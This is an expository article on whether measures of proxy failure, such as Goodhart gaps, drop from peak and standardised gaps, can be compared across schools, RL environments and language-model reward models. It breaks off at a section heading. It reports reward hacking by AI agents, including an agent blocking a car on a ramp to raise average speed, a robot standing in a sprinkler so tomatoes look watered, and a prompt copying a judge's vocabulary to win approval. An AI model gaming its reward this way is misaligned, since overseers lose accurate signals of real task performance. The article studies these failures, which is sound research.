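# Whether Measures of Proxy Failure Can Be Compared Across Domains

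## What a proxy-divergence index is and what comparing two of them requires

A proxy is a measure that people optimise or reward in place of something they want but cannot easily observe. Governments judge schools by test scores, boards pay executives on earnings, social media companies rank posts by the clicks they expect, and AI developers train models against a score that a second model computes. The measure can rise while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse. A proxy-divergence index is a number for how far the two have diverged, and researchers in several fields have developed such indices. Few authors have directly addressed whether these indices share a scale that would let someone say a recommender system's proxy failed worse than a school test did.

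A telephone helpline illustrates the parts of a proxy-divergence index. Its goal is to solve callers' problems. The manager cannot directly observe whether a problem has been solved, so she pays staff a bonus based on a proxy, the number of calls closed per hour. Staff learn to end calls early and transfer the hard ones. To find out how bad this has become, she rings a random sample of callers a week later and asks whether the problem has gone away. This survey is the reference objective, the measure that stands in for the goal when someone calculates the divergence. It is imperfect because callers misremember and faults can return after the survey, and these errors distort any index built on it. The manager also needs a baseline, here the months before the bonus, and some idea of the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard staff have pursued the proxy.

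In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary targets, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (repeated in Goodhart 2006). The American psychologist Donald Campbell observed that the more officials base decisions on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Neither observation includes a measure of how large these effects are.

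### Four families of index

Write $P$ for the proxy and $R$ for the reference objective, with a subscript 0 at the baseline and 1 after optimisation.

The raw gap is the rise in the proxy minus the rise in the reference:

$$(P_1 - P_0) - (R_1 - R_0)$$

A raw gap exists only where the proxy and the reference share a scale. The helpline has no raw gap as things stand, because subtracting a percentage of problems solved from calls per hour is meaningless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a framework paper on how optimisation exploits an evaluator's mistakes in language-model systems, uses the "signed proxy gap", which is the average proxy score minus the average true reward, with no baseline subtracted. Wahi adds that one can also subtract the gap that existed before optimisation, because a proxy may equal the true reward plus a nonzero constant. Such a proxy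 ranks every output correctly, and choosing outputs by it does no systematic harm, yet its signed gap is never zero. Subtracting the baseline gap removes the constant.

The drop from the peak is calculated from the reference alone. Researchers need to measure the reference repeatedly as optimisation pressure grows, not only before and after, and then subtract its final value from its highest. The drop is zero if the reference stalls without falling. Wahi describes such a stall. A revision to a system's prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so the drop is zero even though the proxy gained almost 57 percentage points.

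The standardised gap divides each change by the spread of scores at the baseline before subtracting. The usual divisor is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of an individual score from the average:

$$\frac{P_1 - P_0}{SD_P} - \frac{R_1 - R_0}{SD_R}$$

The helpline can calculate this one, since both terms are now counts of SDs.

The change in correlation does not depend on averages. The manager would check whether the staff who close the most calls are also the ones whose callers report solved problems, and whether this match weakened after the bonus. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the index is the baseline correlation minus the later one.

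The four can look very different on a single episode. Wahi sets up a toy system that produces five possible outputs with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The proxy scores them 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, which is nearly right for the three common outputs and far too high for the two rare ones. Optimisation then shifts probability towards outputs with high proxy scores, controlled by a parameter that runs from 0 to 20. Wahi reports that the average true reward rises from 0.3085 to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398 when the parameter reaches 20, a drop of about 0.27 from the peak.

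His settings also determine the other three indices. The average proxy score rises from 0.30 to 0.92, which gives a raw gap of 0.53. The standardised gap is 1.6 SDs. The correlation between proxy and true reward, taken across the outputs the system produces, falls from 0.93 to −0.99, so by the end the proxy ranking of the likely outputs is almost exactly the reverse of the true one. Someone who compared only the first and last true reward would report a modest improvement. These figures are all correct but describe different things, so an author who reports only one of them has already decided which kind of failure counts.

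### When a comparison is meaningful

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), is the usual starting point for deciding which conclusions a set of numbers can support. It classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On a nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, any one-to-one substitution is allowed. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any change that preserves order is allowed. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so its numbers can be multiplied by one constant and added to another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero, so only the unit can change.

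Philosophers and psychologists later turned this into a test for statements. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale. For example, "January's average maximum temperature was higher than February's" is meaningful because it is true in Celsius exactly when it is true in Fahrenheit. "The maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than a third day's" is not meaningful, since moving the scale's zero can change whether it is true. A false statement can still be meaningful. Open Measure's dictionary entry *Meaningful Statement using Scales* gives the example of a person who claims to be twice as tall as a 20-metre obelisk, which is false in both inches and metres.

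Test scores and survey ratings are interval scales at best, so an index built on them should not depend on the choice of unit or zero point. The signed gap depends on both. Subtracting the baseline removes the dependence on the zero point, since any added constant cancels, but multiplying every score by ten still makes the raw gap ten times larger. The same is true of the drop from the peak. The standardised gap depends on neither, because it divides a score change by an SD, and a change of unit multiplies both by the same factor. Correlation also depends on neither. Stevens lists both the standard deviation and the ordinary correlation coefficient as legitimate on interval scales.

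That is only as good as the claim that the scale's steps are equal. Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists use were really ordinal, and he warned that means and standard deviations go wrong on such scales to the extent that the steps are unequal. He did not want to ban their use, which he granted often leads to useful results. Suppose a satisfaction survey has answers from 1 to 5. Before optimisation, half the users answer 1 and half answer 4, an average of 2.5. Afterwards everybody answers 3, so the reference has gone up by half a point. If the top two answers are relabelled as 6 and 7, which keeps the order intact, the average goes from 3.5 to 3 and the reference has gone down. If only the order of the answers is meaningful, no index that uses their average can show whether the reference rose or fell.

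### Three strengths of claim

People who compare two failures may be claiming quite different amounts.

The weakest comparative claim is that domain A diverged more than domain B, which requires only that the two divergences can be ranked. Goodhart's original remark was also a ranking, but within a single domain. He recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the shocks of 1973–74 gave every reason to expect the relationships economists used for prediction to weaken somewhat, but he found it striking that the breakdowns seemed most extreme among the chosen targets.

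Saying how much more A diverged than B is a stronger claim, and it requires a unit of divergence to mean the same thing for both. Saying that A diverged twice as much as B is stronger still, because it also requires a zero that means no divergence. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But if one temperature change is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

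An index can have a sensible zero and still lack a dependable unit. Suppose the correlation between proxy and reference falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in one domain and from 0.4 to 0.1 in another. The second domain has the larger loss, 0.3 against 0.2. But many researchers prefer to square a correlation and read it as the share of variance that two measures have in common. The losses are then 0.32 in the first domain and 0.15 in the second, which reverses the order. Only the convention for expressing the association has changed, not the units of the underlying scores. So even the weakest of the three claims can depend on a choice that has nothing to do with either domain.

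### A worked example

In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 100 in domain A and from 1 to 5 in domain B. Optimisation raises the proxy by 20 points and the reference by 5 in A, and the proxy by 0.8 and the reference by 0.2 in B. The baseline SD of both the proxy and the reference is 20 points in A and 0.5 in B.

| How the gap is expressed | Domain A | Domain B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 15 | 0.6 | A worse, 25 times over |
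| Both scales stretched to 0–100 | 15 | 15 | Tie |
| Baseline SDs | 0.75 | 1.2 | B worse, by a factor of 1.6 |

The comparison in the top row is the easiest to dismiss. Many authors would report A's scores as fractions of 1, which would make A's gap 0.15, smaller than B's 0.6, without changing anything about A. In this form, "A diverged more than B" is meaningless rather than false under Suppes and Zinnes's definition, and so is the factor of 25.

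The other two rows both pass the invariance test, yet they disagree. Stretching B's scale to 0–100 means subtracting 1 from each score and multiplying by 25, so differences of 0.8 and 0.2 become 20 and 5. If B's answers had been numbered 0 to 8 in equal steps instead, neither the stretched figures nor the SD figures would have changed. But the stretched figures produce a tie, while the SD figures make B clearly worse because B's scores were more tightly bunched to begin with. Suppes and Zinnes grant in a footnote that their condition may be necessary for meaningfulness without being sufficient. Here, invariance rules out the raw figures but can't decide between the other two indices. Anyone who picks one needs a further reason to think that a share of the range, or a baseline SD, amounts to the same thing in both domains.

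Neither of the two remaining families of index allows a comparison here. One measures how far the reference drops from its peak, but the reference rose in both domains, so a before-and-after record shows no drop. The other measures correlation, which cannot be calculated from averages alone.

Wahi defines the signed gap only for rewards with a declared common scale, notes that it changes with the proxy's units or offset, and says that it should not be used to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration. He also wants authors to report the proxy and the true reward separately, whichever gap they calculate. His paper contains no new experiments with language models, but his caution doesn't depend on them because it follows from arithmetic like that in the table. Much depends, however, on what counts as calibration. Stretching two scales to the same length is one kind, and it produced a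 tie in the example only because it assumed that the difference between 1 and 5 on one scale matters as much as the difference between 0 and 100 on the other.

### What has to match

A comparison between, for example, a recommender system and an executive bonus is valid only if it meets four conditions. First, the proxy and reference need a common scale within each domain, or a conversion that does not depend on how someone numbered the answers. Second, if the index divides by a standard deviation, one standard deviation must be a comparable amount in both domains. When the people or policies in a population are very similar, dividing by their standard deviation makes any change look large.

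Comparing two indices also requires knowing how good each reference is. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation, which in practice means independently written tests, expert review or some other imperfect instrument, and he asks that studies state what their independent evaluation measures. In a simulated environment, the researcher may know the reference exactly because she wrote it, but a survey of social media users is a much rougher guide to what they want. Two indices of equal size may not represent equal failures if one relies on a good reference and the other on a poor one.

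Optimisation pressure is the hardest to match. In Wahi's toy system, turning the dial to 20 lowered true reward by 0.27 from its peak. Another method optimises the same proxy by drawing a batch of outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, true reward rises to about 0.680 and then falls towards 0.100 as the batches grow to 4,096, a drop of about 0.58 with the same proxy, reference and starting point. If either procedure stops at its peak, the drop is zero. To compare the failures of a school system three years into a bonus scheme and a model at the end of a training run, one would have to know how far each had moved along a curve like this.

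## Reinforcement learning with a known true reward: dividing by range or by baseline spread

Proxy failure is easiest to measure in reinforcement learning, where the experimenter can write the true reward herself. She still has to choose what to divide the measurement by. Some researchers use the range between the worst and best attainable results, and others use the spread of rewards at the baseline.

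In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent moves through a series of states, such as squares on a grid, and takes an action in each. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent trains on the proxy reward, and the experimenter uses the true reward only to score the resulting policies.

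### Normalised drop height

The index that divides by range comes from Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They rescale the true return so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and they do the same for the proxy. They then train on the proxy under increasing optimisation pressure, written $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent acts at random, and at $\lambda = 1$ it follows the best possible policy for the proxy. If $J(\lambda)$ is the rescaled true return at each level of pressure, the normalised drop height is

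$$\max_{\lambda} J(\lambda) - J(1)$$

This index is the drop from the peak as a share of the attainable range. A value of 0.2 means that after the peak, the true reward fell by a fifth of the distance between the worst policy and the best. The paper's formula is end minus peak, which can never be positive. But the paper counts a drop wherever the index is above zero, so peak minus end fits its results.

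Karwowski and colleagues calculated the index in several kinds of small environment. Some were plain grids from 2×2 to 14×14 squares, and others were grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent walking beside the edge had a 50% chance of slipping. The rest were randomly connected environments of 2 to 512 states and branching trees up to nine levels deep. The researchers varied the discount factor and the share of rewards set to zero, and they applied pressure in two ways. One method gives the agent a gradually shrinking bonus for acting randomly. The other picks actions at random but makes the better ones increasingly likely. The choice of method made no significant difference.

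For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random in the same way, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it. This produced 30,400 data points, and the true return dropped in 19.3% of them (about 5,900).

The 19.3% figure depends on how the experimenters spaced their blends, so it should not be read as the chance that a proxy goes wrong. A study with more proxies close to the true reward would probably have found fewer drops. The figure also includes every drop, however small. Among the cases with a drop, the sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, with many small drops and a few large ones. The regression lines in the appendix imply average drops of only about 1% to 3% of the range.

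A run can also get a perfect score on normalised drop height and still miss out on a lot of true reward. Karwowski and colleagues designed a rule that stops training before the true return can start to fall, given an upper limit on how different the proxy and the true reward are. The rule eliminated every drop in their experiments, so all of these runs score as perfect. But it often stopped training while the true return was still rising, which lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

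### The projected angle

Karwowski and colleagues also measure how different two reward functions are before training, using what they call the projected angle. Any policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The frequencies for all policies fill a solid with flat sides, and each reward function has one direction through this solid in which its return rises fastest. The projected angle is the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction, after discarding any part of the rewards that no policy can affect.

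The angle is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. It doesn't depend on either reward's unit or zero point, so it passes the invariance test and is a candidate for a common scale.

The geometry also explains why the true return can rise and then fall. Suppose a walker in a room wants to get as far east as possible, while her employer wants her to go north-east. At first, every step east also gains ground to the north-east. Then she reaches a wall that runs from north-north-west to south-south-east. She can now get further east only by following the wall south-south-east, which loses ground to the north-east. Similarly, an agent following the proxy improves the true return as long as the angle is below 90 degrees and nothing constrains it. Once it hits a boundary, it has to change direction, and each new boundary brings another risk that the true return will start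 to fall.

Whether the walker ends up worse off depends on the walls as well as the angle between the two directions, so the angle alone is a poor guide to the damage. In the experiments, the correlation between the angle and the normalised drop height was 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8% of the variance in the drop. The number of states had almost no relationship with the drop. Even among small simulations of the same general type, how much harm a proxy does is largely separate from how wrong it is.

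### Four rival indices

The appendix to the paper proposes four other ways to score the same curve of true return against pressure:

- Simple integration multiplies the area under the curve before the peak by the area after it.
- Weighted correlation-anticorrelation combines how steadily the return rises before the peak with how steadily it falls afterwards, and gives more weight to peaks near the middle of the pressure range.
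- Regression angle fits a straight line to each side of the peak and combines the two slopes.
- Relative weighted integration compares the curve with the one obtained by training on the true reward itself, and multiplies the area between them before the peak by the area between them after it.

Karwowski and colleagues report that all of these measures are "highly correlated" with one another and with normalised drop height, and they conclude that a quantitative score for this kind of failure is meaningful. They chose normalised drop height because it is the simplest. They compared the measures on a separate dataset of what they say is 40,000 environments, though the batches they list add up to 4,000. They included only curves where the drop came after a pressure of 0.3, to avoid selecting adversarial examples.

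A high correlation across thousands of curves doesn't mean that two indices will agree about a particular pair. Suppose two curves both climb in a straight line from 0.4 to 0.8 at half pressure, then one falls to 0.7 and the other to 0.1. Their normalised drop heights are 0.1 and 0.7. Simple integration ranks the milder failure as worse, giving about 0.11 for the first curve and 0.07 for the second, because a curve that stays high has more area under it. Someone comparing just two domains therefore can't rely on the average agreement.

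### Where the worst and best policies come from

Rescaling returns to a range of 0 to 1 requires knowing the worst and best attainable returns. Both are routine to calculate in an environment with a few hundred states. Value iteration finds the best return by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values settle. Running it with the sign of every reward flipped finds the worst.

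The calculation needs a complete list of states and the exact probability that each action leads from one to another. Nobody has these for a school system or a social media platform. Even most simulations of realistic size have too many states to list, so researchers train an agent to approximate the best policy, with no guarantee that it gets close.

Even where the calculation is possible, dividing by the range has another problem. The range depends on the return of the worst policy, which may be nothing like anything the agent would do. Suppose true returns run from 0 to 100, and training on the proxy takes the true return from a peak of 80 down to 60. Divided by the range, the drop is 0.2. If a distant corner of the environment also had a pit, and a policy of deliberately jumping into it scored −300, the range would be 400. An agent that never went near the pit would behave exactly as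 before, but its 20-point drop would now be 0.05.

### Falling below a base policy

The index that divides by baseline spread uses neither end of the range. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under the behaviour they have in mind. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for smooth traffic when people drive normally. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but nobody would call this a good proxy going wrong, because the negative reward never tracked the goal.

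Laidlaw and colleagues define both a correlated proxy and reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A proxy counts as correlated if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

This correlation is closely related to the projected angle, since a correlation is also the cosine of an angle. However, the correlation weights each state-action pair by how often the base policy visits it, so it can change with the base policy, whereas the projected angle depends only on the environment and the two reward functions.

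Laidlaw and colleagues applied the definition to five tasks. In all five, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy without restraint pushed the true reward below the base policy's. The scores below are medians over five training runs.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy | After training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
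| Traffic control | Average speed of all cars | Short average commute | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic control | Omits the political cost of some decisions | Includes it | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Blood glucose | Puts the cost of insulin first | Low health risk for the patient | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | Score from a small reward model | Score from a larger reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato gridworld | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes actually watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

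In the traffic task, the agent controls a few of the cars near a motorway on-ramp. It learned to stop a car on the ramp permanently, which let the cars on the motorway drive fast while everyone behind the stopped car waited. In the gridworld, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where it sees every tomato as watered.

The base policies come from different sources. In the traffic task, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. In the glucose task, it imitates an established insulin controller, and in the pandemic task, it imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used. For the language model, it is the model before any training on rewards. For the gridworld, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement. A different percentage would have changed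 the baseline score, the spread and probably the correlation.

In the language-model task, unlike the others, the experimenter doesn't know the true reward and uses a better proxy in its place. A reward model is trained to predict which responses people prefer, and researchers often use a large one as the standard for judging a small one. Here the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the "true" reward was one with 8 billion. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it as well.

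### Trying to rank the five tasks

All five tasks meet the same definition, but their scores are in different units, so the raw losses can't show which proxy failed worst. Four of the tasks have a score for an agent trained directly on the true reward, and that agent's gain over the base policy shows how much improvement was available. Dividing the loss by this available improvement is a rough substitute for range normalisation. The loss is about 41 times the available improvement for traffic, 18 times for glucose, 1.8 times for the pandemic and 1.3 times for the gridworld.

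These ratios are less reliable than they look because both ends of the scale are uncertain. The traffic simulation has no worst policy to set the bottom, since commute times grow for as long as the simulation runs with a car blocking the ramp. The traffic figure therefore depends on when someone stopped the simulation. Even in the gridworld, a toy environment, training on the true reward did not find the best policy. It produced a score of 8.54, but one of the agents that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the proxy, with a penalty for straying from the base policy, scored 9.17. Using 9.17 as the top of the scale lowers the gridworld's ratio from 1.3 to about 1.1.

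### A guarantee in baseline SDs

The standardised gap is $g_P - g_R$, where $g_P$ is the rise in the proxy and $g_R$ is the rise in the true reward, each measured from the base policy and divided by its own baseline SD. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on $g_R$ for a given $g_P$.

It needs a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Let $p$ be the share of its time that the base policy spends on a given state and action, and $q$ the share that the new policy spends on it. The χ² divergence adds up the following over all states and actions:

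$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(q-p)^2}{p}$$

χ² is zero when the two policies behave identically. If the new policy keeps only a fraction f of the base policy's behaviour, without changing the proportions within that fraction, χ² is 1/f − 1. Keeping half gives a χ² of 1, and keeping a fifth gives 4. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless.

The derivation takes four steps.

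1. Convert both rewards to standard scores, $z_P$ and $z_R$, by subtracting the average under the base policy and dividing by the baseline SD. Both then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, and the average of their product is $r$.
2. Take the combination $z_P - r z_R$. Its average under the base policy is 0, and its variance is $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$.
3. Under the new policy, the average of this combination is $g_P - r g_R$. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits how far any average can move when behaviour changes. It can move by at most the baseline SD multiplied by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

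$$g_P - r g_R \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

4. Rearrange to isolate the true gain:

$$g_R \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g_P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is the bound that the paper states as its Theorem 5.1.

Suppose the proxy rises by 1 SD and its correlation with the true reward is 0.8, so that $1 - r^2$ is 0.36. If χ² is 1, the square root of $(1 - r^2)χ²$ is 0.6, and the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 SD. If χ² is 4, the square root is 1.2 and the guarantee is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25 SD. The proxy gain is the same in both cases, but in the second the true reward may have fallen, though by no more than 0.25 SD. The guarantee changes sign at a χ² of about 2.8, which corresponds to keeping roughly a quarter of the base policy's behaviour.

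The highest possible guarantee is lower for a weak proxy than for a strong one, despite the factor of $1/r$, because a policy can't raise the proxy by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ baseline SDs. When χ² is 1, the highest possible guarantee is 0.5 SD for a correlation of 0.8 and only about 0.1 SD for a correlation of 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues also show how to construct, for any correlation between 0 and 1, an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee never rises above zero.

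They use the bound mainly to design a training method. Their agents maximise the proxy minus a penalty that grows with χ². With the best penalty setting, training on the same five proxies that had failed produced more true reward than the base policy in every task. So calling a proxy "hackable" describes the result of optimising it without limit, and the change in true reward measured after a more cautious training run can have the opposite sign.

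The guarantee is in baseline SDs, but the paper's tables don't give enough information to express the losses in the five tasks in the same unit. They list the baseline SD of the proxy for the four simulated tasks, but not that of the true reward.

### A tighter bound

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the definition and change the guarantee. They consider every reward function that has the required correlation with the proxy under the base policy, find the one that would make a given policy look worst, and train the agent to do as well as possible against it. In the same notation, their bound is

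$$g_R \ge r g_P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g_P^2}$$

The new element is the subtraction of $g_P^2$ inside the square root. Some movement away from the base policy is needed to raise the proxy, and only the remaining movement can lower the true reward without changing the proxy. In the example with χ² of 1, a proxy gain of 1 SD accounts for all of the movement. The guarantee rises from 0.5 to 0.8 SD, and the true gain is exactly 0.8, because only one way of shifting behaviour could have raised the proxy that much. With χ² of 4 the guarantee hardly changes, from −0.25 to −0.24. The new bound gives a better estimate of the gain within the region where a policy is provably safe, but it doesn't extend that region, because both bounds cross zero at the same point.

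Liu and colleagues report that their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier method, across five environments. The unit is still the baseline SD, and the guarantee still depends on a correlation measured under the base policy. For behaviour the base policy never shows, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad.

### Two divisors, two verdicts

Range normalisation and baseline SDs can disagree about whether a proxy has failed, because they measure from different starting points. In a hypothetical environment, the worst policy scores 0, the best scores 100 and a sensible base policy scores 40. Optimising one proxy raises the true return to 70 before it falls to 60. Optimising another raises it to 45 before it falls to 35. The normalised drop height is 0.1 for both, but only the second involves reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, since 60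 is above the base policy's score and 35 is below it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) counts a proxy as misspecified if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the best attainable. The paper focuses on settings with no high-performing base policy, where beating a poor one would not mean much. By this standard both proxies failed, with shortfalls of 40 and 65 points. Calculating these shortfalls again requires knowing the best policy.

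Outside small simulations, baseline SDs are the more practical choice, since anyone who can observe and score ordinary behaviour can calculate them. But the SD in this bound is unusual because it is the spread of true reward across the moments of a single policy's behaviour, such as one car's journey second by second. In a school study, the SD is normally the spread of scores across pupils. A fall of half an SD in a traffic simulation is therefore measured against a different kind of variation than a fall of half an SD in a test score.

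## Language-model reward models: three indices for one failure

Most measurements of proxy failure in language models use a stand-in for the true reward because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, the stand-in is a large reward model.

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number for a response. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how developers build one. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developers adjust the reward model until the difference between its two scores predicts those choices. Under the standard formula, the probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ is

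$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance and a lead of two points to an 88% chance. Adding a constant to every score changes none of these predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. Developers then train the language model itself, the policy, to write responses that score highly.

To find out whether the responses really got better, someone would have to ask people again at every stage of training. The differences are often small, so each measurement needs many human judgements.

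### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with a second reward model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They used these labels to train and test smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model is the reference objective, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture the further error from its mismatch with what people want.

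They measured optimisation pressure by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ is the probability that the starting model gives to a response and $q$ is the probability that the optimised policy gives to it, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum q \log\frac{q}{p}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A policy that keeps half of the starting model's behaviour, in unchanged proportions, has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, and one that keeps a fifth has 1.61. The same two policies have χ² divergences of 1 and 4, so the two measures of movement are not interchangeable. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the square root of KL, which they call $d$.

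They applied pressure in two ways. Best-of-n sampling, the batch method from Wahi's toy system, leaves the model alone and keeps the best-scoring of $n$ responses. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, but the curves had different shapes:

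$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β depend on properties of the proxy, including its size and the amount of data used to train it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

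Both curves start at zero because the researchers shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A drop from the peak on these curves is therefore in SDs, so it combines two families of index, the drop from the peak and the standardised gap. The researchers rescaled the proxy scores differently, to best predict how confident the gold model was in each preference.

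The two coefficients describe different kinds of failure. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting for high proxy scores raises the gold score half as fast as the proxy score but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues therefore link α to losses from noise. They attribute most of the eventual fall, and so most of β, to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For both methods, β shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger.

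β can't serve as a general index of how badly a proxy fails, even across the two methods in the same paper, because it is in gold SDs per nat in the first formula and gold SDs per square-root nat in the second. The same KL divergence also represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. In best-of-n sampling, KL grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, whereas in reinforcement learning it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning used far more KL both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A policy can also change in ways that raise KL without affecting either score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher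 gold score.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* varied the amount of preference data, but did not find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. For $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence, they prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

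$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of data, a limit of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 SDs, and 8 nats allows at most 4. Beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ nats, further movement offers no more true reward and risks a fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached for each, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They divided the gains by a fixed gold SD. When the labels contained no noise, the square root of $\log M$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variance in the peaks. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%). The experiments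 used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing responses, so they did not test the formula on a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

If the formula holds more widely, the point at which a proxy starts to do harm depends heavily on how much data its developers collected. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6. If $p$ is close to 1, a policy 9 nats from its starting point would be well past the useful limit with 600 comparisons but well within it with 300,000. A researcher who measured both at 9 nats could mistake a difference in annotation budgets for a difference between domains.

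Other researchers have changed the unit of the reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its reference is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 prefers the policy's response to one from the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula still fits, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But α and β now describe changes in a percentage, and the same change in reward score can change the win rate by different amounts. By the formula for preferences, increasing the policy's lead in reward score from 0 to 1 raises the win rate from 50% to 73%, while increasing it from 2 to 3 raises the win rate only from 88% to 95%. The same loss of quality therefore lowers the win rate less for a policy that wins nearly all its comparisons than for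 one that wins half.

The win rate also depends on the judge. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) considers the win rate of best-of-n sampling against the starting model when the proxy is the judge. This win rate is $n/(n+1)$, so it reaches 99% with 99 responses and keeps rising with $n$, even when $n$ is large enough that the true reward is falling.

### A rolling correlation and a regret gap

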